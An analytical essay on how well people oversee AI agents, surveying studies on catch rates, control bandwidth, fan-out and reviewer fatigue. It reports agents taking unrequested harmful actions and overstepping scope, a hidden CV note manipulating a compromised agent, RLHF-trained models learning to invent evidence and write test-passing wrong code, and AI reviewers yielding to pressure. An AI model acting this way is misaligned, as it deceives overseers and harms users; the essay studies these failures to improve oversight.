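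Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

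### Inattention and inability

An overseer can miss a bad action because they didn't look carefully, or because they couldn't have recognized it even if they had. Fewer prompts and better-timed interruptions may fix inattention, but an overseer who can't recognize the problem needs more expertise or better evidence. Anthropic's testers mostly seem to have been inattentive, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

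In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the harder problem of noticing that an agent is acting against its user's interests. They gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to complete with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, an agent helped a manager choose between job applicants, but a hidden note in one CV had manipulated the ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

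| Warning | Participants who noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A dialog that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The study counted "unsure" answers as noticing the attack, and only 2.7 percent of participants could describe the attack correctly. Many had been absorbed in finishing the task, which suggests inattention. Interrupting them helped, but three quarters still noticed nothing when a dialog stopped their work. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants, though the gap was less than three percentage points when participants saw only the disclaimer. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent.

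People also overestimate how much their attention rises with the stakes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1 percent of software practitioners said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated a medical task the most dangerous of the nine, but noticed only 7.3 percent of the attacks in it.

The clearest evidence on why people miss errors comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, and the researchers traced what happened with the other 43.

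| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different fault | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it.

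Most participants who missed a defect had therefore made some effort, but their checks could not have exposed it. Some could probably have done better, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more care. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they were no more likely to check.

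Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring inability, because judging was the participants' only job. The 86 programmers looked at short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement.

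The errors were easy to overlook. For example, one function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI-written assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it ignored pairs of identical numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. Adding AI-written explanations of the assertions did not make people more accurate overall. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and made people more confident than they were with no explanation.

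### A display that saved time and raised false confidence

Agents that operate a web browser leave a long record, or trace, of their reasoning, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, that tested whether a better display of this trace helps people find mistakes.

The first study used the existing display of Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had guessed the children's price because it couldn't find it. Half of the participants in those six attempts noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

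The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the differences. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

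The researchers then built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and compared it with the old display.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because people rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The new display saved time, but it also made people more confident in their mistakes. This overconfidence could do more harm outside a laboratory, where someone who feels sure is unlikely to check again.

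The display may explain some of the false confidence, because it put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had met according to its trace, even if the trace was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of each effect is very uncertain, but the result matches the effect of poor explanations on programmers.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied interfaces designed to manipulate people, for example into paying for something they don't want. It found that people fell for these designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. This caution can also cause false alarms. Supervisors also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. Focusing on the agent left them less attention for the page itself, so they could miss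 tricks outside the agent's immediate path.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Training can make an agent harder to judge, though these studies treat that difficulty as fixed. An agent that learns from people's approval benefits from looking right as well as from being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to look right without teaching it to be right.

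Researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | from 41.0% to 65.1% |
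| Reading, from general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before, so people's approval mostly no longer reflected quality. Although nobody had asked either kind of model to mislead people, the reading models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to argue consistently for them. The programming model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the tests people tended to try, and its code was harder to read.

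The experiment gave people little chance to judge well. They had three minutes per reading question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The study therefore shows what happens when overseers have too little time, as is common, but not whether they would fail with ample time. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgement, based on the finding that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The models were also much smaller than those of 2026.

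Later work has concentrated on the mechanism. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) explains in theory how training on a flawed reward can make a model jump to a different style that is persuasive but wrong, because that style earns the most reward, rather than just slow its progress towards correct answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's preference data biases the reward, which then makes the model more inclined to agree with its users uncritically.

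Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People didn't object in 91 percent of these 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that many people didn't hold their first choices firmly, though it doesn't prove that those choices were wrong.

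Wu then deliberately reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10 percent of them lowered the standard measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on the closest comparisons, where people are probably least reliable, did far more damage than reversing the same number on clear comparisons. A developer could therefore train on many careless judgements and see little sign of it in the usual tests.

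Careless approvals of an agent's actions could have a similar effect if developers train on them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of such a feedback loop, in which training reinforces the results of poor oversight. They also argue that long use of agents erodes the skills overseers need.

### Agents that argue their case

Agents often explain why they want to do something, and a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about British policy. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6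 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Knowing more about an issue gave people only modest protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little.

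Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with harmful aims could sway the people who audit them, but they didn't test it. They instructed their AI systems to persuade, and the topics were political opinions rather than commands that might delete a folder. An overseer can also check many facts about an agent's action independently, which is harder to do for an opinion about tax. Still, the result on speed and length suggests that limiting how much an agent can write in support of its own request would be an easy precaution.

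### When reviewers disagree

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions are bad, and sometimes even experts disagree. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional security testers labelled 4,897 actions by AI agents according to whether each went beyond what the user's request allowed. They judged that 7.7 percent did. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

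This agreement looks better than it is because most actions are harmless. Two expert reviewers who each flag 7.7 percent of actions and agree at that level will give the same answer about 95 percent of the time, mostly because both approve the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, each would flag 77, but only about 51 would be flagged by both. So about a third of the actions that one reviewer considers overreach look acceptable to the other.

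Disagreement can have several causes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators often disagreed about whether a program was correct. That question has a definite answer, so at least one of them must have been wrong. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied from day to day, and participants who noticed wanted different things. One might use the average price, another the highest and a third the weekend price. In a different task, one of these three participants received five of six recipes and decided that was good enough.

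When people want different things, a mailbox owner's choices should be judged by the owner's own wishes, so an outside reviewer's disagreement isn't evidence that the owner made a mistake. Some participants in the browser studies also changed their minds after seeing what the agent had found. A refusal can therefore be right even if the agent did exactly what the person had asked for an hour earlier.

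### Where people judge well

People are much better at recognising good work than at catching bad work. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants accepted between 83 and 100 percent of the correct answers, depending on the summary. This keeps false alarms low, but an overseer who accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, would also raise few false alarms.

People also do well when a failure is visible. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily dealt with defects that made the automatic checks fail. Seeing one failure may make people look harder for the next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

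Expertise in the task helped too. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Overseers apparently need to understand the work more than the tool, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

AI can help people review an agent's work, but the kind of help matters. Explanations did not help the programmers judging assertions. Organised evidence looks more promising, since the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues judged 81 percent of requests correctly with it, compared with 68 percent with a conventional prompt. A good aid therefore gives people something they can check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that must find important choices an agent made without telling its user,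 such as an assumption about an unclear requirement, and point to evidence the user can check.

Such a monitor also needs information about what the user wanted. When the AI reviewers tested by Caldwell and colleagues saw only a general set of rules, they caught almost no overreach. With the user's request and more context, the best of them scored 0.66 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with one another corresponded to 0.78. AI reviewers can also be pressured into changing their judgments. In tests by Wu, 13 language models judged which of two responses was better and then received a message pressing them to change their answers. The typical model did so about 91 percent of the time.

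AI reviewers can't replace people on questions that only the user can answer. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. An AI reviewer could have pointed out the assumption to all 12, but each would still have had to say whether it was true.

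## Control bandwidth: how much a person can decide

Even an overseer who judges every action perfectly can direct only as many actions as they have time to judge. The fourth premise of the case for choice-level feedback is that one person can make enough of these judgements. Control bandwidth is how much of an agent's behaviour a person can determine in a given time, measured in decisions or bits. It depends on how many decisions the person makes per hour, how much information each decision carries, and how much of the agent's behaviour each decision governs.

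Suppose a mailbox owner needs 30 seconds to answer a permission prompt, 2 minutes to set a standing rule and 10 minutes to choose among eight plans. A rule has three settings (allow, ask or never) and covers 500 later actions, while a plan covers 50.

| Type of input | Decisions per hour | Most bits per decision | Most bits per hour | Actions governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
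| Standing rules | 30 | 1.6 | 48 | 15,000 |
| Choices among eight plans | 6 | 3 | 18 | 300 |

An hour of answering prompts can convey the most bits, but it governs the fewest actions. Rules govern far more actions, though the owner would run out of useful rules long before the hour was up. The three inputs also differ in how much they leave to the agent. An answer to a prompt settles whether one particular message goes in the bin, while a plan to "clear out old newsletters" leaves the agent to decide which newsletters are old.

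### How many bits an answer carries

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. Picking one of eight plans therefore conveys 3 bits, because three questions that each halve the list would identify the same plan. The choice conveys less if some options are more likely than others. An owner who takes the first of eight plans 80 percent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, conveys about 1.3 bits per choice.

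A yes or no conveys at most 1 bit, and less if one answer is more likely. If a person approves with probability p, an answer conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Users of Claude Code approve about 97 percent of permission prompts. At that rate an approval is so predictable that it conveys only 0.044 bits, while a refusal conveys 5.06. The average is 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06, or about 0.19 bits per prompt. It takes more than 15 such answers to convey as much as one free choice among eight plans. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so a yes or no to a plan conveys about 0.96 bits, five times as much as an answer to a prompt.

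Even 0.19 bits is an upper limit. Some answers may be predictable from the type of action, for instance if users always let the agent read files and refuse only deletions. The formula also counts careless answers as information. In the earlier mailbox example, the perfect, mediocre and random overseers all approved 98 percent of actions, so the formula gives each of them 0.14 bits per answer. But the mutual information, which measures how much their answers reveal about whether an action is bad, is 0.14 bits for the perfect overseer, 0.04 for the mediocre one and zero for the one who refuses at random. Poor judgement therefore reduces control bandwidth even if the person answers just as many prompts.

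### Limits from cybernetics and control theory

Three older results seem to put a minimum on how much information a person must supply. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the first, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a system faces D kinds of disturbance, its controller has R possible responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then at least D/R different outcomes remain, however well the controller chooses. If an agent makes eight kinds of mistake and its owner has two possible corrections, at least four different outcomes remain. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least 3 minus 1, or 2.

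The law explains why a person who can edit an agent's proposal has more control than one who can only answer yes or no. But its main condition doesn't hold for refusals, because nothing happens whether the person refuses to let the agent delete a folder, email a stranger or buy a lounge pass. A single refuse button can therefore prevent many kinds of harm, but producing the right action in many different situations requires the person or the agent to have a more varied set of responses.

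Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gave a related limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measured a system's disorder by its entropy, the number of bits needed to specify its state. For each bit a controller learns about the system, it can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could remove without observing the system.

Suppose a message is equally likely to be in any of eight folders, which is 3 bits of disorder. The agent can only move it a fixed number of folders along, wrapping from the eighth back to the first. If the agent knows nothing about where the message is, any move leaves all eight folders equally likely. If the owner says which half of the folders the message is in, the agent can move it back four places when it is in the last four. The message is then certain to be in one of the first four folders, so one bit of information has removed one bit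 of disorder.

The comparison with a controller that doesn't look is essential because some commands work whatever the current state is. If the agent had a command that moved the message to the inbox from wherever it was, it could remove all 3 bits of uncertainty without learning anything. Stopping an agent works in the same way, since a person can stop everything it is doing without knowing what that is.

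The data-rate theorem, which control theorists including Girish Nair and Robin Evans established in the early 2000s, applies to systems whose errors grow unless corrected. In the simplest case, the error grows by a factor a, greater than 1, at every step. To keep the error within bounds, the controller must receive more than log₂ a bits per step. Each bit can at best halve the range in which the error might lie, so if that range doubles every step, one bit per step only just cancels the growth.

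If an agent's departure from its owner's wishes doubled every hour, the owner would have to supply more than one useful bit an hour. At 0.19 bits per answer, that means at least six permission prompts an hour. But an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes isn't unstable in this sense and may need no correction at all. There is no agreed way to measure the growth factor a for an agent that tidies a mailbox, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how often its owner must step in.

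### Ten bits per second

A person's own speed is another limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, which is 2 words, or about 10 characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Perception isn't much faster. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds and takes in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which is about 12 bits per second.

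The rates they collected vary by a factor of about ten:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rate covers only information that affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as how much uncertainty about the task's outcome a person can eliminate per second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the person presses it does not.

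Zheng and Meister conclude that a direct link between brain and computer would do little to help people communicate with AI. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists partly to solve this bandwidth problem, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can handle.

Permission prompts use very little of even this small capacity. If a person spends 5 seconds on each and conveys 0.19 bits, the rate is about 0.04 bits per second, or 1/250 of 10 bits per second. The narrowness of the question limits the rate, rather than the person's speed. By the same arithmetic as for typing, a 20-word instruction carries about 100 bits, as much as 500 answers to permission prompts, and a fast typist can enter it in 10 seconds. A person can easily tell an agent more with one written instruction than with a morning of approvals,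 even though much of the information in the instruction only settles the wording, since a polite request and a curt one may lead to the same action. Deciding what to ask for may also take much longer than typing it.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A person may still have enough bandwidth to direct an agent despite these limits, because the number of bits needed depends on what the agent can already predict. Suppose the agent has to file a message in one of eight folders. If it gives each folder an equal chance of being the right one, the owner must supply 3 bits. If it gives the right folder a 90 percent chance and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, the owner needs to supply only about 0.75 bits on average. Zheng and Meister similarly argue that a paralysed person can get a robotic exoskeleton to fetch and lift a drink with a few spoken words if the robot predicts its user's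 likely requests.

A 97 percent approval rate can therefore mean either that the agent predicts its user's wishes so well that there is little left to correct, or that the user has stopped reading. Both cases produce 0.19 bits per prompt, and distinguishing them requires a test with planted bad actions.

When an agent correctly predicts 90 percent of a person's choices, the person gains nothing by confirming those, so their few corrections have to reach the other 10 percent. If the agent is confident about its mistakes, it won't ask for input on them, and spare bandwidth for other decisions won't help the person correct them.

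Bits also measure how surprising an answer is, regardless of how much depends on it. Suppose an owner approves 1,000 filing decisions, each of which would take a minute to fix if it were wrong. Fixing all of them would take about 17 hours. A single "stop" that prevents the agent from deleting a month's work saves ten times as much, yet it conveys only a few bits. The owner needs enough bandwidth at the moments that matter, and an average over the day doesn't show whether they have it.

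### How many agents one person can run

Research on robot teams uses a more practical measure, based on time. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others, so in its usual form the measure is

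fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

The same formula can describe someone who supervises several coding agents.

| Situation | Time the agent works alone | Time the person needs | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 10 min | 2 min | 6 |
| Short tasks, plus 3 minutes to recall what each agent was doing | 10 min | 5 min | 3 |
| Long tasks, with the same review time | 60 min | 2 min | 31 |
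| Long tasks, with review time growing in proportion | 60 min | 12 min | 6 |
| Long tasks, with only a glance at the result | 60 min | 0.5 min | 121 |

Longer tasks let a person run more agents only if review time grows more slowly than task length. If each agent does six times as much work alone but the result takes six times as long to review, a person who could run six agents before can still run only six.

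These figures also assume perfect timing, with each agent finishing just as the person becomes free. If the times in the first row are averages and the actual times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), a person with six agents will be idle about 19 percent of the time, yet each agent will wait nearly 3 minutes for the person on average. Someone who wants to respond quickly to an agent in trouble has to run fewer agents than the formula allows.

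The fan-out in the last row reaches 121 because the person hardly looks at the work, so a high fan-out doesn't mean that the person controls all those agents. Fan-out is safer to use for robots, whose failures are usually easy to see, than for coding agents, which can misunderstand a request and keep producing plausible work for hours. A supervisor who measures neglect time by how long such an agent keeps going will overestimate it.

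### What people decide in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how people use their bandwidth. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. These decisions covered planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and execution (for example, which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

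On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, each starting with a prompt from the user. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100, and wrote about 2,400 words in response.

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research puts the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, one turn of 2,400 words takes about 10 minutes to read, and the four turns of a session take about 40. Reading one turn aloud would take 15 minutes at 160 words a minute, the narration speed that Zheng and Meister use. The true time could be longer, because code is slower to read than prose, or shorter, because users may not see everything that Claude writes. The average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who read every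 word in that time could send at most about 120 prompts a week, even if writing them took no time.

Reading time also limits fan-out. If Claude needs 5 minutes to do the work and the user needs 10 to read the output, the fan-out is 1.5, too low to keep two agents busy. People who run several agents at once must skip most of the output or rely on something shorter, such as a summary or test results.

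This division of decisions may still suit most users. Someone who wants a website usually has opinions about what it should do but few about what to name its files. But the percentages give every decision equal weight, and an execution decision that deletes the wrong database can matter more than any planning decision. Users also make only 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude makes the other 30 percent, including some about when the job is finished.

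Claude also did more per prompt when users left more of the planning to it. It took about 8 actions per turn when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. It also did more for experts, taking about 12 actions and writing about 3,200 words per prompt in typical sessions, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. At the average reading speed, an expert would need 13 minutes to read that output and a novice 2.5.

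One interpretation is that experts fit more direction into each prompt. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce, and who notices when it mishandles an unusual case. A prompt that states those rules governs many later actions because it specifies in advance what they should achieve. Experts also succeeded more often than novices. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at the intermediate level or above.

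The effect of expertise on each prompt is probably smaller than the raw figures indicate. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up a five-point expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more words of output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more words, compared with 140 and 433 percent before adjustment. The rating is also partly circular, because Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, including how precisely users phrased their directions.

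### Longer tasks and the same working day

The amount of work that can follow one instruction is growing quickly. METR measures this with the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

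A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Suppose a person can review work in a tenth of the time needed to do it by hand. A 27-hour task then needs 2.7 hours of review, so one person can check about three a day. If the trend continues for a year, the agent will finish 270-hour tasks, and reviewing one will take 27 hours, or more than three working days. The agent may do the work in far less than 27 hours, because the horizon measures how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs.

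A person who wanted to keep making 20 percent of the execution decisions would run into the same problem. They would make 8 decisions in a task that has 40, but 80 in a task that has 400, with no more time in the day. Either their share has to fall, or each decision has to govern more of the work. Plans, standing rules and a tree of questions answered beforehand can help each decision govern more.

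An agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so this length doesn't show how long the agent can safely work alone. If the agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would mean 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 hours and 99 percent success only on tasks of about 23 minutes. A constant failure rate is a crude assumption. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes or 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

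The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

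Everyday work also depends more on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge than test tasks often do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, like work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

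If Naam is right, people in ordinary jobs have more time to adapt than METR's figures suggest. Part of the gap may come from information that only the user has, which would make human input more valuable on real tasks than on tests. But if task length rises more slowly, the same shortage of review time still arrives later, unless reviewing also gets faster.

The number of decisions a person cares about may grow more slowly than the amount of work. Someone having a house built makes more decisions than someone having a shed built, but the decisions don't increase in proportion to the bricks. METR's figures measure only the length of the work, so they can't show how much extra bandwidth a longer task requires.

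### A simulated reviewer who tires

The calculations so far assume that every hour of a person's attention is equally good. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose judgement gets worse with every request, so asking more questions can make the system less safe.

The model starts with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deploying software. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never run. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the others, which means that it sends them to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges the ℓth request correctly is

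r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th, and it stays there.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the escalation threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

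| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best guard escalates 80 of the 125 actions, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones get through. If a guard escalates all 125, about 47 dangerous ones get through.

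An extra request makes the reviewer less reliable on every request that follows. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is about to judge the 45th request and will see 15 dangerous actions right after it. The reviewer's reliability is now 60 percent. If the guard inserts one more request, reliability on each of the 15 later actions falls by 2 percentage points, so the reviewer will catch 0.3 fewer of them on average. The extra request adds an average of 0.6 catches times the probability that its action is dangerous, so it is worth making only if that probability is above 50 percent. A much smaller risk would justify asking a fresh reviewer with few requests ahead.

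This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. Turan presents the result as a consequence of that assumption and calls for a study that measures the curve in real reviewers. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and one person decided which ones counted as dangerous. When three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

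The assumed curve overstates how well reviewers do at the start, because it treats a fresh reviewer as perfect. Anthropic's test with professional testers found that real people miss dangerous commands from the beginning and catch fewer as a session goes on. The curve may understate performance later, because the simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue. If a person could rest after every 25 requests and return fully fresh, no dangerous command would get through under the formula, even if the guard escalated everything. Five fresh reviewers handling 25 requests each would do equally well.

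The reviewer's capacity also matters more in these results than the choice of threshold. With a capacity of 50, a guard that escalates everything lets 39 percent of the danger through, which is slightly better than the best guard can do with a capacity of 25. If real fatigue works similarly, a developer who gives reviewers breaks, or divides the requests among more of them, may gain more than one who only adjusts how often the agent asks.

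## Whether people keep the deciding role over time

A tired reviewer recovers after a break, but people may also lose the deciding role gradually, over months. Users may get used to letting an agent run without asking them. Developers may give the reviewer's job to another model, and people who rarely do a task themselves may forget how to tell good work from bad. The argument that choice-level feedback keeps people directing the agent therefore depends on their staying in the loop and remaining able to judge its work.

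### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around ten sessions.

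Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a law requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. A rough calculation supports that reading. If a user who approves actions by hand sees five prompts per turn and refuses 3 percent of them, that user makes 15 refusals in 100 turns. A user who turns approvals off gives up all 15, while interruptions reportedly rise by only 4 per 100 turns.

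One interruption can redirect an agent's whole approach, so it may steer the agent as much as several refusals. But many interruptions don't correct anything. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 percent. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3 turns out of 100.

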